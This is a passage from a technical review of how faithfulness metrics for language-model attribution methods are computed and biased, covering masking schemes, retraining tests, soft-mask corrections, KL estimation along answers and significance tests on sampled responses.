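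The Noiser paper compares its method with nine others, not including ReAGent, on six Qwen, Llama and Gemma models and three datasets: LongRA, WikiBio and Known, a set of factual completions. Its faithfulness score combines Soft-NC and Soft-NS into one number, again as a log-ratio to random. Noiser scored highest on all 18 model-dataset combinations. It averaged 1.81 on Known, 5.07 on LongRA and 5.58 on WikiBio, while the best of the other methods averaged 0.59, 3.01 and 3.67.

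For eight of the nine other methods, the LongRA scores for the two-billion-parameter and nine-billion-parameter Gemma models are identical to four decimal places. Two models of such different sizes would not produce this by chance, so at least one set of scores is probably a copying error. The results on Known and WikiBio don't have this problem.

Combining the two tests also hides which one a method passed. In the ReAGent results, Soft-NC often exceeded random by several times as much as Soft-NS did, so a high combined score could come almost entirely from Soft-NC, the removal test.

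### When an explainer resembles the test

Noiser, Soft-NC and Soft-NS all perturb embeddings and check for a change in the prediction. A method may have an advantage on a test that works the same way. In the extreme case, the test deletes a single token and measures the Hellinger distance. An explainer that ranked tokens by deleting each in turn and measuring that distance would always pick the best token, because it would already have run the test.

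That is fine if the test measures exactly what we mean by faithfulness. But tests have flaws, such as sensitivity to unnatural inputs, and an explainer that shares those flaws scores higher because of them. The advantage should shrink when the test removes many tokens at once, since the tokens that matter individually may not be the ones that matter together.

Ghasemi Madani and colleagues provide one check with a quite different test. They gave a second language model the top-ranked half of the words in each prompt and asked it to guess the missing word. On average, it guessed correctly for 45 per cent of the prompts in Known with the words chosen by Noiser, and for 51 per cent with those chosen by occlusion, which works much like feature ablation. Noiser's large lead over occlusion therefore depended on the test. The second test measures what another model can infer from the words rather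 than what the first model relied on, so it is not a better measure of faithfulness.

HETA is a more direct case, because it has a distance between distributions inside the explainer. Pramanik and colleagues score each token as

score of token i = Mᵢ (β Sᵢ + γ KLᵢ)

KLᵢ is the KL divergence from P to the distribution with only token i masked. Sᵢ measures the curvature of the predicted token's log-probability with respect to token i's embedding, to detect effects that gradients miss. Mᵢ is a weight based on how much information flows from token i to the prediction through the model's attention layers. β and γ are both 0.5 by default.

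HETA's evaluation used Soft-NC and Soft-NS, which are based on the Hellinger distance. On GPT-J, the KL term alone scored 2.23 on Soft-NC and 1.21 on Soft-NS, the lowest of the six versions tested. Curvature alone scored 2.89 and 1.45, the attention-based weight alone 3.12 and 1.52, and the full method 9.78 and 2.31. KL and the Hellinger distance compare the same kind of distributions, but on these figures that similarity was no advantage in itself, perhaps because the KL term masks one token at a time while the tests disturb all of them.

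The figures are hard to rely on, however. Pramanik and colleagues list GPT-J scores for nine competing methods, but five of the rows match, to two decimals, averages that Zhao and Shan had published across six models. Four of those five rows appear under a different method's name. For example, the ContextCite row contains the earlier averages for input-times-gradient, and the attention rollout row contains those for LIME.

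ReAGent scores 1.68 on LongRA with GPT-J, although Zhao and Shan reported 5.477 for the same model and dataset. HETA scores 10.3, which would be nearly 30,000 times the random score if the logarithm is natural. The comparison of HETA's parts gives the full method an average Soft-NC of 9.78 across the datasets, but its three scores in the main results average 7.8.

Until someone reruns the comparison, we can't use it to determine how HETA ranks against other methods, and the result for KL alone is weak evidence. A sounder way to check for bias would be to score the same attributions with two or more distances and two kinds of mask, and see whether the ranking changes.

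### Jensen–Shannon divergence for finding the source of an answer

Evaluators can also use these distances to produce an attribution. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, do this for systems that retrieve documents and give them to a language model along with a question. To find which sentence an answer came from, they remove one sentence of the documents at a time and compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the next-token distributions with and without it. They sum the divergence over the answer's tokens and pick the sentence with the highest total.

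The tests covered four Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models on three sets of questions. In the hardest set, MuSiQue, the documents contain 94 sentences on average. An attribution counts as correct if the chosen sentence is the one the dataset marks as the source. The method was more accurate than its competitors by an average of about 10.7 per cent.

Li and colleagues then replaced Jensen–Shannon divergence with KL, total variation, Wasserstein distance and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares distributions using a chosen measure of similarity between tokens. Jensen–Shannon divergence gave the best trade-off between accuracy and computation on MuSiQue.

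Their explanations for this result vary in strength. They correctly point out that KL becomes enormous when the model gives almost no probability to a token after the sentence is removed. They also object, with good reason, to Wasserstein distance and MMD, because there is no standard measure of how far apart two tokens are in a vocabulary of 152,000, and because an exact Wasserstein distance would take too much computation to be practical.

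Their case against total variation is less convincing. They call it too coarse because moving 5 per cent of the probability between unlikely tokens gives the same distance as moving 5 per cent away from the top token, although only the second change would ruin the answer. Total variation does treat the two changes equally, but Jensen–Shannon divergence often gives more weight to the change between unlikely tokens. If the top token falls from .60 to .55 and the runner-up rises from .30 to .35, the divergence is about .0015 nats. If a group of unlikely tokens loses its combined probability of .05 to a different group, the divergence is .035 nats, over 20 times as much. Jensen–Shannon divergence may still find the right sentence more often, but not because it gives less weight to changes in unlikely tokens.

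The comparison also doesn't test faithfulness. The sentences marked in the dataset support the right answer, but a model may have relied on a different sentence or on what it learned in training. Total variation could therefore be worse at finding the marked sentence without being worse at measuring how far the mask changed the prediction.

Jensen–Shannon divergence has the advantage of a fixed range, which makes thresholds possible. Li and colleagues suggest a threshold of .02 bits, which they describe as roughly the noise level. If no sentence reaches it, they suggest that the system report that it found no supporting evidence instead of naming the sentence that came closest. For comparison, mask A's divergence is .0008 bits and mask B's is .22 bits.

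*IHDec* (Liu, Jang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to parts of a conversation. It removes the operator's instructions, the user's messages or the model's earlier replies, and measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence each time. When the user's messages have more influence than the operator's instructions, which should take priority, the method adjusts the next-token probabilities to restore that priority. This raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 23 to 51 per cent on conversations with conflicting instructions, but lowered that of Qwen3-8B from 85 to 80 per cent on conversations without conflicts. The gains suggest that the divergence carries some information about influence, although part of the effect must come from the adjustment itself. The divergence measures only the size of an influence, so a message that makes the model refuse can score as high as one that it obeys.

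### When only the top probabilities are available

These measures need the probability of every token, but a commercial service may return only the most likely ones. Suppose a service returns the top four tokens for the film sentence, before and after masking.

The simplest approach is to keep the tokens that are on both lists and pool everything else into one token called "other". This gives a lower bound on all four measures, because gains and losses inside the pool cancel.

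Pooling the unlisted tokens as "other" works well for mask A. Both lists contain "studio", "company", "firm" and "corporation", and "other" has probability .16 in each. The pooled total variation distance is .03, which here equals the true distance. An evaluator who can't see the rest of the vocabulary can't rule out that the mask moved all .16 to different unlisted tokens, so they can only conclude that the distance is at most .03 + .16 = .19.

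Pooling is useless for mask B because it gives a distance of 0 even though the two lists share only one token, "studio". That token has probability .30 on both lists, which leaves .70 for "other" on both.

The limit on div@K gives a better bound. Mask B's div@4 is at least .38, because "company", "firm" and "corporation" had a combined probability of .54 before masking and have at most .16 after it. The total variation distance can't be smaller than div@4, so it is also at least .38. In a large vocabulary, it could be as high as .70, if "studio" were the only overlap between the two distributions. The true distance is .44.

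The ranges for mask A (.03 to .19) and mask B (.38 to .70) don't overlap, so four probabilities from each run are enough to tell which mask did better. Longer lists narrow the ranges. If two lists contain the same tokens and each covers .99 of the probability, the uncertainty is at most .01.

KL is the worst choice here. By the same reasoning, mask B's KL from P to Q is at least .46 nats, but it has no upper limit because "company" could have any probability down to almost zero. If an evaluator fills in the missing probabilities with a tiny number, the result depends on which number they choose. For mask B, making that number a thousand times smaller would add .54 × ln 1000 ≈ 3.7 nats, more than five times the true KL of .65.

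## How the choice of masking changes the scores

P depends only on the model and the sentence, but Q also depends on how the evaluator hides words. Two evaluators with the same model, sentence and attribution can get different values of div@K if one deletes the low-ranked words and the other replaces them.

### Five ways to hide a word

Suppose a keep test on the film sentence retains "Studio", "executive", "employee" and "film". The table shows what the model then receives, with invented replacement words.

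| Mask | Input |
|---|---|
| Deletion | Studio executive employee film |
| Hiding from attention | Studio executive employee film |
| Random replacement | Studio executive copper Tuesday employee orbit seven film |
| Plausible replacement | Studio executive and former employee at another film |
| Zeroed embeddings | a random subset of the words, with zeros for the rest |

Deletion shortens the input and puts the words on either side of the gap next to each other. This can create pairs that were not in the original, such as "executive employee", so deletion can add misleading evidence as well as remove evidence.

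Hiding a token from attention leaves every word in its original position but stops the other tokens from drawing information from the hidden one. Hiding the last token doesn't fully remove its influence, because the model predicts the next token from its representation of the last one, which starts from that token's own embedding. If the input ends in "a film", some information about "film" still reaches the prediction when a removal test hides it from attention, whereas deleting "film" makes the model predict what follows "a".

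Random replacement preserves the length of the input, but the new tokens have meanings of their own. Plausible replacement, which ReAGent uses to compute its scores, produces more natural text, but the model suggesting the words may restore what the mask was meant to hide. Given "Studio executive", it might well suggest "film" for the missing last word, and a removal test would then find little change even if "film" had been essential.

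Soft-NS and Soft-NC zero the embeddings at random, with probabilities set by the attribution scores. Huang and Chan describe a version that makes one draw per token, so a token with a score of .9 keeps its whole vector in about nine draws out of ten and loses all of it in the others. They average the results over 15 draws. Averaging the 15 distributions before measuring the total variation distance from P gives a result no larger than the average of the 15 separate distances, because opposite changes in different draws can cancel.

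### Hidden words and random words in SyntaxShap

Amara and colleagues masked the low-ranked words in their keep tests in two ways, by hiding them from attention and by replacing them with random tokens from the vocabulary. The choice made little difference on Mistral 7B, but on GPT-2 the explanations scored slightly lower on faithfulness with random tokens. Amara and colleagues suggest that random tokens change the context, and therefore the meaning of the remaining words. The attribution methods ranked in the same order with both masks.

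The mask in the test is therefore unlikely to explain why feature ablation did worse than random scores on Mistral. But the agreement is only between two masks, and both leave the model with fragments of a short sentence. If fragments distort the prediction similarly under both masks, the two sets of scores can agree and still be misleading.

### Strange inputs

The main objection to masking is that Q may change because the input is out of distribution, or unlike the model's training data, rather than because the model lost evidence. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, put zero vectors, random tokens and arbitrary masks in this category. They argue that a faithful attribution must predict the effect of altering the input, and that the model must have been trained on inputs altered in the same way. Ordinary masking tests check the first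 condition but don't meet the second.

A broader output metric does not separate the effect of lost evidence from the effect of a strange input. Mask B, for example, made "the", "and" and "set" much more probable. The kept words may have lacked the clues that pointed to "company" and "firm", or the model may favor common words whenever the input is a broken sentence. The total variation distance is .44 in either case, while fidelity is 0, so the broader metric captures more of both effects.

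Comparing a method with random scores helps, since a random mask of the same size also breaks the sentence, but masks of the same size can break it to different degrees. For example, keeping "employee of a film" leaves a normal English phrase, while keeping "Studio", "is", "of" and "a" does not. A method that tends to select neighbouring words may beat random scores partly because its masked inputs are more natural.

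Another partial control is to remove the same number of tokens in two orders, least important first and most important first, and take the difference in damage to the answer. This cancels any damage that both orders cause equally, but not damage that depends on which words are missing. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used this control with Llama 3.1-8B on 350 reading-comprehension questions. Measured by textual overlap with the original answer, the difference was −.006 for random importance scores, close to the expected zero, and .323 for the best method.

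### Retraining the model

A more thorough response is to train on masked inputs, so that they resemble the model's training data. Hooker and colleagues proposed this for image classifiers in 2019 and called it ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The evaluator computes an explanation for every image in the dataset, removes the highest-scoring pixels from each, trains a model from scratch on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. Low accuracy counts in the explanation's favour because it suggests that the removed pixels held the information needed for the task. Many popular attribution methods did no better on this test than a random choice of pixels.

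Critics have blamed the test for some of these failures. *F-FIDELITY* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024), drawing on earlier work, notes that the pattern of missing words can reveal the answer. If an attribution always removed the last word from negative film reviews but never from positive ones, a retrained model could recognise negative reviews by the missing word.

A second problem is that ROAR tests a retrained model, while the attribution explains the original one. Suppose a review contains both "dreadful" and "refund", and the original model relied only on "dreadful", so an attribution that marks only that word is correct. Once "dreadful" is removed, the retrained model can learn to use "refund" and remain accurate, so ROAR gives the correct attribution a poor score.

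Cai, Ardoin and colleagues describe a third problem, the "sign issue", in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*. ROAR removes the features with the highest scores, so features with large negative scores stay in the image even though they may be highly relevant. A feature that supports the class being explained can still get a negative score if it supports another class more strongly. The same can happen with next tokens. If a word adds .5 to the logit of "studio" and 1.5 to that of "company", the probability of "studio" falls from .30 to .23.

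Cai and colleagues propose keeping the highest-scoring features and retraining on those, or fine-tuning the existing model on them to save time. They tested three gradient methods on three image datasets, with 90 per cent of the features removed. All three methods did worse than random under ROAR, but when they kept the highest-scoring features instead, integrated gradients came first every time. Fine-tuning only the final layer, on a tenth of the data, was about 100 times faster than full retraining.

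They take integrated gradients' lead as a sign that their test works, because that method has more theoretical support. But on a larger image model, Swin Transformer, integrated gradients did little better than random in the same test, and they blame the method for this result. Their argument would be stronger if they could tell which explanation was better without relying on theory.

### Fine-tuning on random masks

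Zheng and colleagues' method, F-Fidelity, does not use explanations in training. The evaluator fine-tunes a copy of the model on inputs with up to a fixed share β of their elements removed at random. Because the removal is random, it carries no information about any particular explanation, and the same copy can be used to evaluate every attribution method.

The test also limits how much it removes. Instead of deleting all the top-ranked tokens, it deletes a random share α of them, and never more than β of the whole input:

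tokens removed = min(α × tokens selected, β × tokens in the input)

For example, if an explanation selects six words of a ten-word sentence, α is .5 and β is .2, the test removes two of the six, because three would exceed the limit. It repeats this with different random choices and records how often the model still gives the right label.

To check the metric, Zheng and colleagues needed explanations whose order of quality they already knew, so they took a good explanation and replaced 0 to 100 per cent of it with noise, in steps of 20 points. The noisier versions should score worse. They calculated the rank correlation between this order and the order given by each metric. In the removal test, a correlation of −1 is a perfect result, and +1 means the metric ranked the explanations in reverse order.

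On CIFAR-100, a set of small images, the plain removal test scored .81 for explanations from the GradCAM method, which means it mostly ranked noisier explanations above cleaner ones. ROAR scored .99, and F-Fidelity scored −.60. On a second image dataset, plain removal scored −.97, ROAR .63 and F-Fidelity −1.

The case for F-Fidelity is weaker for text. Zheng and colleagues tested an LSTM, an older type of neural network, on film-review sentences and on yes-or-no questions. Averaged over removal rates from 5 to 95 per cent, the plain removal test already scored −1.00 on both datasets. F-Fidelity scored −.99 on the film reviews and −1.00 on the questions.

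Ranking versions of one explanation from clean to pure noise is much easier than choosing between two good methods that disagree. Fine-tuning changes the model less than training a new one does, but the evaluator is still testing a copy that may have learned to rely on different words. This is a particular concern when the evaluator wants to explain why one specific language model gave "studio" a probability of .30. F-Fidelity counts correct labels, so an evaluator would also have to adapt it to compare next-token distributions.

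Madsen and colleagues avoid the need for a copy by including masks in the model's original training. Their company, Guide Labs, built Steerling-8B, a language model trained to fill in randomly masked tokens. The share of masked tokens varies from none to all, so training covers inputs with any amount missing. This meets their second condition, but it doesn't help explain models trained without masks. Masking based on an attribution may also hide words in patterns that are rare under random masking, such as all the nouns at once.

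### When one method keeps more text

Soft masks have a further problem, which Huang and Chan identified. The attribution scores decide how many words the mask keeps as well as which ones. If a text has m tokens with scores s₁ to sₘ, the expected share kept is the average score:

π̂ = (1/m) Σᵢ sᵢ

A method that gives high scores to everything keeps more of the text in the keep test, which raises Soft-NS, and removes more in the removal test, which tends to raise Soft-NC. Huang and Chan measured this effect with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on IMDb film reviews.

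| Method | Expected words kept | Soft-NS | Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 8 | .032 | .004 |
| Attention | 17 | .052 | .004 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | .089 | .005 |
| Input × gradient | 19 | .086 | .006 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | .087 | .006 |
| Saliency | 21 | .087 | .006 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | .138 | .013 |
| Random | 80 | .132 | .005 |

In the keep test, random scores reached .132 and DeepLIFT, an established attribution method, reached .087, but the random scores also kept four times as many words. Across all eight rows, the rank correlation between the number of words kept and Soft-NS is about .83. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients with attention and has the highest Soft-NS.

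The row for random scores is also odd because its Soft-NS and Soft-NC add up to only .137. If the scores were uniform between 0 and 1, s and 1 − s would have the same distribution, so both tests would keep tokens with the same distribution of probabilities. The average distance from P would then be the same in both, and Soft-NS and Soft-NC would have to add up to at least 1. The random scores may have averaged well below .5, in which case the removal test left the model with more text than the keep test did.

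### Equalising the amount kept

Huang and Chan's correction raises every score to a power α, chosen separately for each method and input so that the average comes to a target π:

(1/m) Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

A power below 1 raises the scores and a power above 1 lowers them, but neither changes their order. The evaluator then runs the usual tests with the new scores. Huang and Chan call the results π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC.

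Suppose method A gives three tokens scores of .9, .5 and .1, and method B gives them .81, .25 and .01. Both methods rank the tokens in the same order, but A keeps 1.5 tokens on average and B keeps 1.07, so A would probably do better on Soft-NS. For π = .5, A's scores already average .5, so its α is 1. B's α is .5, which takes the square root of each score and gives .9, .5 and .1. These are the same as A's scores, so the two methods will get identical results.

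Huang and Chan repeat the test for every π from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05 and use the area under the resulting curve as the overall score. In the example, the powers and scores change as follows.

| Target π | α for A | α for B | Scores after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| .3 | 2.74 | 1.37 | .75, .15, .00 |
| .5 | 1 | .5 | .90, .50, .10 |
| .8 | .24 | .12 | .98, .85, .58 |

At π = .8, even the lowest-ranked token is kept more than half the time, so the test depends less on the ranking than at π = .3.

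The correction cannot reach every target average if some scores are exactly 0 or 1, because raising them to a positive power does not change them. For instance, if a method gives zero to two-thirds of the tokens, its average score cannot exceed a third. Evaluators have to decide how to treat these scores, which are common in methods that explain a prediction with only a few tokens.

### The corrected results

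Huang and Chan applied the corrected tests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on five datasets. In the keep test, every method had a higher average than random scores on both models, but the top methods were close together and none was clearly the best. Only input × gradient was in the top three on both models.

Grad-ELLM had the highest average in the removal test on both models, but this result is less secure than it looks. On one model, its average of .919 depends heavily on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which it scored 2.398. Without BoolQ, its average would be .550, behind value zeroing (.568), attention (.567) and DeepLIFT (.552). Huang and Chan also tuned the number of model layers Grad-ELLM uses, trying several settings for each dataset and model and keeping the one that scored best.

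ReAGent, which had led by a wide margin in Zhao and Shan's original tests, did no better than random scores in the corrected removal test. It averaged .761 against .779 for random scores on one model, and .502 against .499 on the other. On TellMeWhy and WikiBio, which Zhao and Shan had also used, it fell below random scores on both models. It beat random scores in the keep test, averaging .459 against .427 and .419 against .365.

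These results don't overturn the original ones, because Zhao and Shan tested GPT and OPT models. Huang and Chan also ran a shortened version of ReAGent that stopped after at most 32 rounds, far fewer than Zhao and Shan's version needed on average, so it may have stopped before its scores settled. Still, the new results make it more likely that part of ReAGent's original lead came from how much text each method's mask removed.

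ReAGent also did poorly without soft masks. Huang and Chan ran tests that removed or restored words in ranked order, 5 per cent at a time, and recorded how often the predicted label flipped. ReAGent was within .01 of random scores in both tests on both models. All the other methods clearly beat random scores in the test that restored words.

The scores can also depend on whether the model recalculates its attention weights after masking. Normally it does, so hiding one word changes how it uses the others. Huang and Chan also tried keeping the weights from the full input, which isolates the effect of the hidden word's content. In the removal test, Grad-ELLM then fell from first to seventh of nine methods on one model but remained first on the other. So a change in the masking procedure can reorder the methods, even though two masks gave the same ranking in *SyntaxShap*.

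### Kept fractions for acc@K and div@K

Acc@K and div@K are open to the same bias, because the more words a mask keeps, the closer Q will usually be to P, whichever words they are. Amara and colleagues avoid this by keeping the same share of the words for every method. If an evaluator instead kept every word with a score above .5, they might keep six words of the film sentence for one method and two for another. The first method would then probably have the better acc@K and div@K, even if its ranking was worse.

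Even when the share of words to keep is fixed, the amount of text kept can vary. Half of a five-word sentence has to be rounded to two words or three, which is 40 or 60 per cent of the sentence. Two masks that keep the same number of words can also keep different numbers of tokens, because some words contain more tokens than others.

Testing one masking share is not enough, because the ranking of the methods can depend on the share. For example, two methods might have the following div@4 scores for the film sentence. The scores are invented, and lower is better.

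| Share of words kept | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | .55 | .70 |
| 50% | .41 | .35 |
| 75% | .20 | .04 |

Method X is better at picking the two most important words, and method Y is better at ranking the rest. X would look better if a paper reported only the 25 per cent result, and Y would look better if it reported only the 50 per cent result. The averages, .39 for X and .36 for Y, don't show that the curves cross.

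All methods also score the same at both ends of the curve. When every word is kept, div@K is 0 and acc@K is 1 for any attribution, and when none is kept, the model gets the same empty input whatever the attribution. An average over a wide range therefore includes shares of words kept at which the methods can hardly differ, which makes the gaps between them look smaller.

The curve can also show how many words mattered. Zheng and colleagues prove this for F-Fidelity's removal test in an idealised case, where the input divides into tiers of equally important elements and the explanation ranks the tiers correctly. The score rises as the explanation grows to include the whole top tier. Once the limit on removals applies, a larger explanation only adds less important elements to the pool from which the test draws, so the score falls. The turning point can therefore show the size of the top tier,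 but finding it requires scores at more than one kept fraction.

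## From one token to a sampled answer

The measures so far compare two next-token distributions, but users see whole answers, which are often sampled. A model writes an answer one token at a time, and each distribution depends on the prompt and the tokens already written. To compare answers with and without the mask, an evaluator can hold one answer fixed and compare P with Q at each position, compare the probabilities of all possible answers, or sample answers under each condition and compare the two groups.

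### Averaging along a fixed answer

The evaluator first has the model answer the full prompt and keeps that answer, y₁ to yₘ. At position t, the model receives the full prompt followed by the answer's first t − 1 tokens, which gives Pₜ. It then receives the masked prompt followed by the same tokens, which gives Qₜ. The score is the average distance:

(1/m) Σₜ D(Pₜ, Qₜ)

D can be any of the distances between distributions. On TellMeWhy and WikiBio, where the model writes more than one word, Zhao and Shan compute Soft-NS and Soft-NC at every fifth token and average the results. Skipping the other tokens saves a good deal of computation because ReAGent must produce a separate attribution for each position.

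Suppose the model generates "Tokyo, Japan" after the prompt about a traveller staying in Japan's capital, and the mask replaces "Japan" in that prompt with "France". The example below uses invented probabilities and omits the comma.

| Token in the fixed answer | Full prompt | Masked prompt | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | .95 | .05 | .90 |
| Japan (after "Tokyo") | .97 | .95 | .02 |

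The average distance is .46, the same as for a mask that moved .46 of the probability at both positions, so it doesn't show that the mask changed one prediction and barely affected the other. In longer answers, the decisive token has even less weight in the average. If the answer had 20 tokens and the other 19 distances were all .02, the average would be .064. An evaluator who checked every fifth token would get .24 if "Tokyo" was among the four tokens checked, and .02 if it wasn't. Reporting the largest distance along with the average helps, as long as the evaluator checks every position.

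The .02 for the second token is misleading for another reason. The masked prompt no longer mentions Japan, but the fixed answer already contains "Tokyo", which is enough to predict "Japan". If the model had written its own answer to the masked prompt, it would probably have begun with "Paris" and continued with "France".

*PromptExp* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) faces the same problem when it combines attributions for successive tokens into one explanation of the whole answer. By default it uses five positions, either evenly spaced or those where the model gave its chosen token the highest probability. The paper argues that a confident model probably understands the prompt better, but a model can also be confident because its own earlier words make the next one easy to predict. In the Tokyo example, "Japan" has the higher probability, so keeping only the most confident position would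 drop "Tokyo".

Dong and colleagues also discard any importance that falls on earlier answer tokens and rescale the rest to add up to one, so the final explanation doesn't show how much the model relied on its own earlier output. In their worked example, this discards .33 of the total importance at the third position.

### The chain rule for KL

The model's probability for a whole answer is the product of its probabilities for each token, given the tokens before it. To compare the exact distributions over answers with and without the mask, an evaluator would have to compute this product for every possible answer under both conditions. This is impractical because GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁹⁴ different answers of 20 tokens.

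KL divergence offers a way round this, because the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, use this chain rule:

KL(P‖Q) = E [ Σₜ KL(Pₜ‖Qₜ) ]

On the left, P and Q are distributions over whole answers. On the right, E is the average over answers sampled from the model with the full input, and Pₜ and Qₜ are the next-token distributions at position t of such an answer. The end-of-answer marker counts as a token, so the formula also covers differences in answer length.

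The sum of the per-token KL divergences along one answer sampled from P is therefore an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence between the distributions over whole answers. A greedy answer doesn't give this estimate, because it is chosen deterministically rather than sampled. For total variation, the expected sum of the per-token distances is only an upper bound on the distance between the distributions over whole answers, which can be much smaller.

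To apply the rule to the Tokyo example, suppose the first token is always "Tokyo" or "Paris", with probabilities of .95 and .05 for the full prompt and .05 and .95 for the masked one. The KL for this token is 2.65 nats. The second token adds about .005 after "Tokyo" and, we assume, nothing after "Paris", so the total is still about 2.65. Positions where nothing changes lower an average but not a sum. However, a sum tends to grow with the length of the answer, so a long answer can have a high KL without a large change at any single position.

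The simplest way to estimate the KL is to sample several answers from the model given the full input and average the log-ratio of each answer's probabilities under P and Q. This estimate is unbiased but noisy. For example, a sample of "Tokyo, Japan" gives 2.97 nats, but one time in twenty the model writes "Paris", which gives −2.94 nats, even though the true KL cannot be negative.

Amini and colleagues reduce the noise by computing the exact KL over the whole vocabulary at each position of the sampled answers. In the example, an answer that begins with "Tokyo" gives 2.655 and one that begins with "Paris" gives 2.650. Sampling still determines the tokens in each answer, but it no longer adds noise at each step. This estimator is never negative, and its variance is never higher than the simple estimator's. It needs no extra model runs because the model already computes the full distributions.

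They tested the estimators on GPT-2 before and after training it to write positive film reviews, using 512 prompts and 4,000 sampled continuations of each. The average KL was 6.76 nats. With one sample per prompt, the standard deviation was .16 for the simple estimator and .11 for theirs, so theirs needs about half as many samples for the same precision. A popular alternative, which adds a correction to keep every estimate positive, gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. It is inaccurate for answers that are rare under P but common under Q. For example, it would give 15.1 for a draw of "Paris, France".

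This experiment compared two models on the same prompts, whereas a masking test compares one model on two prompts. The formulas are the same, but the gain in precision may differ.

### Masking three tokens

*XPROMPT* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of *JoPA*, measures both the probability of the original answer and the text of the new one. It searches for the three prompt tokens whose joint removal most reduces the probability of the original answer. In "Write a story about the doctor and his patient", for example, "doctor" and "patient" suggest each other, so removing only one changes little. The search starts with the three tokens that have the largest gradients, tries swapping one of them for another from the prompt, and keeps each swap that lowers the probability further.

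They tested the method on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B, with about 110 prompts from each of three datasets. Their main measure is

probability ratio = P(original answer | masked prompt) / P(original answer | full prompt)

They also report KL from the masked to the full prompt, the opposite direction to the chain rule above. Then they have the model answer the masked prompt and compare this answer with the original one. BLEU measures how many word sequences the two answers share, and the cosine similarity of their sentence embeddings (vectors that represent a text's meaning) measures how close they are in meaning. The table gives the results for Llama-2 on questions about mental health. A better explanation has a higher KL and lower values in the other columns.

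| Tokens masked | Probability ratio | KL | BLEU | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three at random | .958 | .023 | .723 | .787 |
| Integrated gradients | .836 | .117 | .646 | .687 |
| Captum, one token at a time | .760 | .189 | .640 | .663 |
| XPrompt | .710 | .238 | .575 | .602 |

XPrompt's lead on the probability ratio is unsurprising, since its search minimises the ratio's numerator. Comparing the text is a more independent check, and XPrompt's lead on it is sometimes small. On a set of news articles, XPrompt's ratio was .604 against .817 for integrated gradients, but their BLEU scores were .692 and .713.

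Masking three random tokens barely changed the probability ratio, which Chang and colleagues take as support for their approach. Yet the new answers differed considerably from the old ones, with a BLEU of .723. The length of the answers may partly explain this. Chang and colleagues define the ratio for the whole answer, but their values look more like averages per token. If each token of a 100-token answer kept .958 of its probability, the whole answer would keep only about 1.4 per cent (.958¹⁰⁰). A single different token early in the answer can also change the tokens that follow.

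The table has no row comparing the full prompt with itself. If the model samples its answers, two answers to the same prompt will also differ, so the mask would not cause all of the loss in BLEU.

Regenerated answers cause a different problem for one of Dong and colleagues' measures. It averages the drop in log-probability of the original answer's tokens, but it appears to take the second set of probabilities from the new answer, position by position. If the original answer began with "Tokyo" and the new one were "She is in Tokyo", the measure would use the probability of "Tokyo" at the point where the model was about to write "She", and would show a large drop although the meaning was the same.

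They also enter a log-probability of zero when a service doesn't return a token's probability. That means a probability of one, so a token that has become too unlikely to appear on the list counts as certain. Their measure based on similarity in meaning avoids both faults and did best in their tests, but those tests asked for one-word answers, "positive" or "negative", so they provide little evidence about longer ones.

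### Comparing two groups of answers

If a model samples its answers, two groups of answers to the same unmasked prompt can differ by chance. A mask has an effect only if the answers with and without it differ by more than this. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) turns this comparison into a significance test. The test works for any change to a prompt, including a mask, and needs only the text of the answers.

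The evaluator draws k answers to the original prompt and k to the changed one, and converts each to an embedding. The evaluator then computes the cosine similarity of every pair of answers to the original prompt, and of every pair with one answer from each prompt. With k = 10, there are 45 pairs of the first kind and 100 of the second. If the change had no effect, the two sets of similarities should differ only by chance. Rauba and colleagues measure the difference between them with Jensen–Shannon divergence.

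To find out how large a divergence chance alone would produce, the evaluator pools all 2k answers, splits them at random into two new groups and repeats the calculation many times. Then

p = (1 + number of shuffles with at least the observed divergence) / (1 + number of shuffles)

The evaluator has to shuffle the answers rather than the similarities, because similarities that involve the same answer are correlated. Shuffling reuses the answers already drawn, so it requires no further runs of the model.

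Rauba and colleagues tried this on a healthcare question by putting an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" in front of it. For GPT-4, "doctor" gave a divergence of .22, which was not significant, and "comedian" gave .32 (p < .001). Without the shuffles, .22 might have looked like a real effect. Across eight roles and nine models, 18 of the 72 results had p < .05, compared with the three or four expected by chance.

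An evaluator who masks each token in turn also runs many tests. The simplest correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so for a 20-token prompt .05 becomes .0025. Five answers per group are then too few, because ten answers can be split into two groups of five in only 252 ways, and the lowest possible p-value is 1/252, or about .004.

The test is better suited to removing words than to keeping them. In a removal test, a significant result is evidence that the masked words mattered. In a keep test, the evaluator hopes to find no difference, but a small sample makes that result more likely whether or not the explanation is good. Rauba and colleagues point out that a non-significant result doesn't show that the two distributions are the same. They also found changes harder to detect in longer prompts.

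The test can miss a large change even with unlimited samples. Suppose the model answers "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and a mask makes it always answer "yes". Two original answers match half the time, and so do an original and a masked answer, so the two collections of similarities have the same distribution and the divergence is zero. The masked answers all match one another, but the test never compares them. Maximum mean discrepancy, which Li and colleagues tried for finding the source of an answer, would detect the change because it uses the similarities within both groups as well as between them.

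Comparing answers by meaning has advantages over comparing them by wording. KL treats "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" as two different answers, an example given by Rauba and colleagues. When they used measures of shared wording in their test, the test reacted to trivial changes. But the results also varied with the embedding model, and an embedding may place an instruction and its negation close together. Evaluators should read some of the answers before trusting the score.

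### Temperature and top-p

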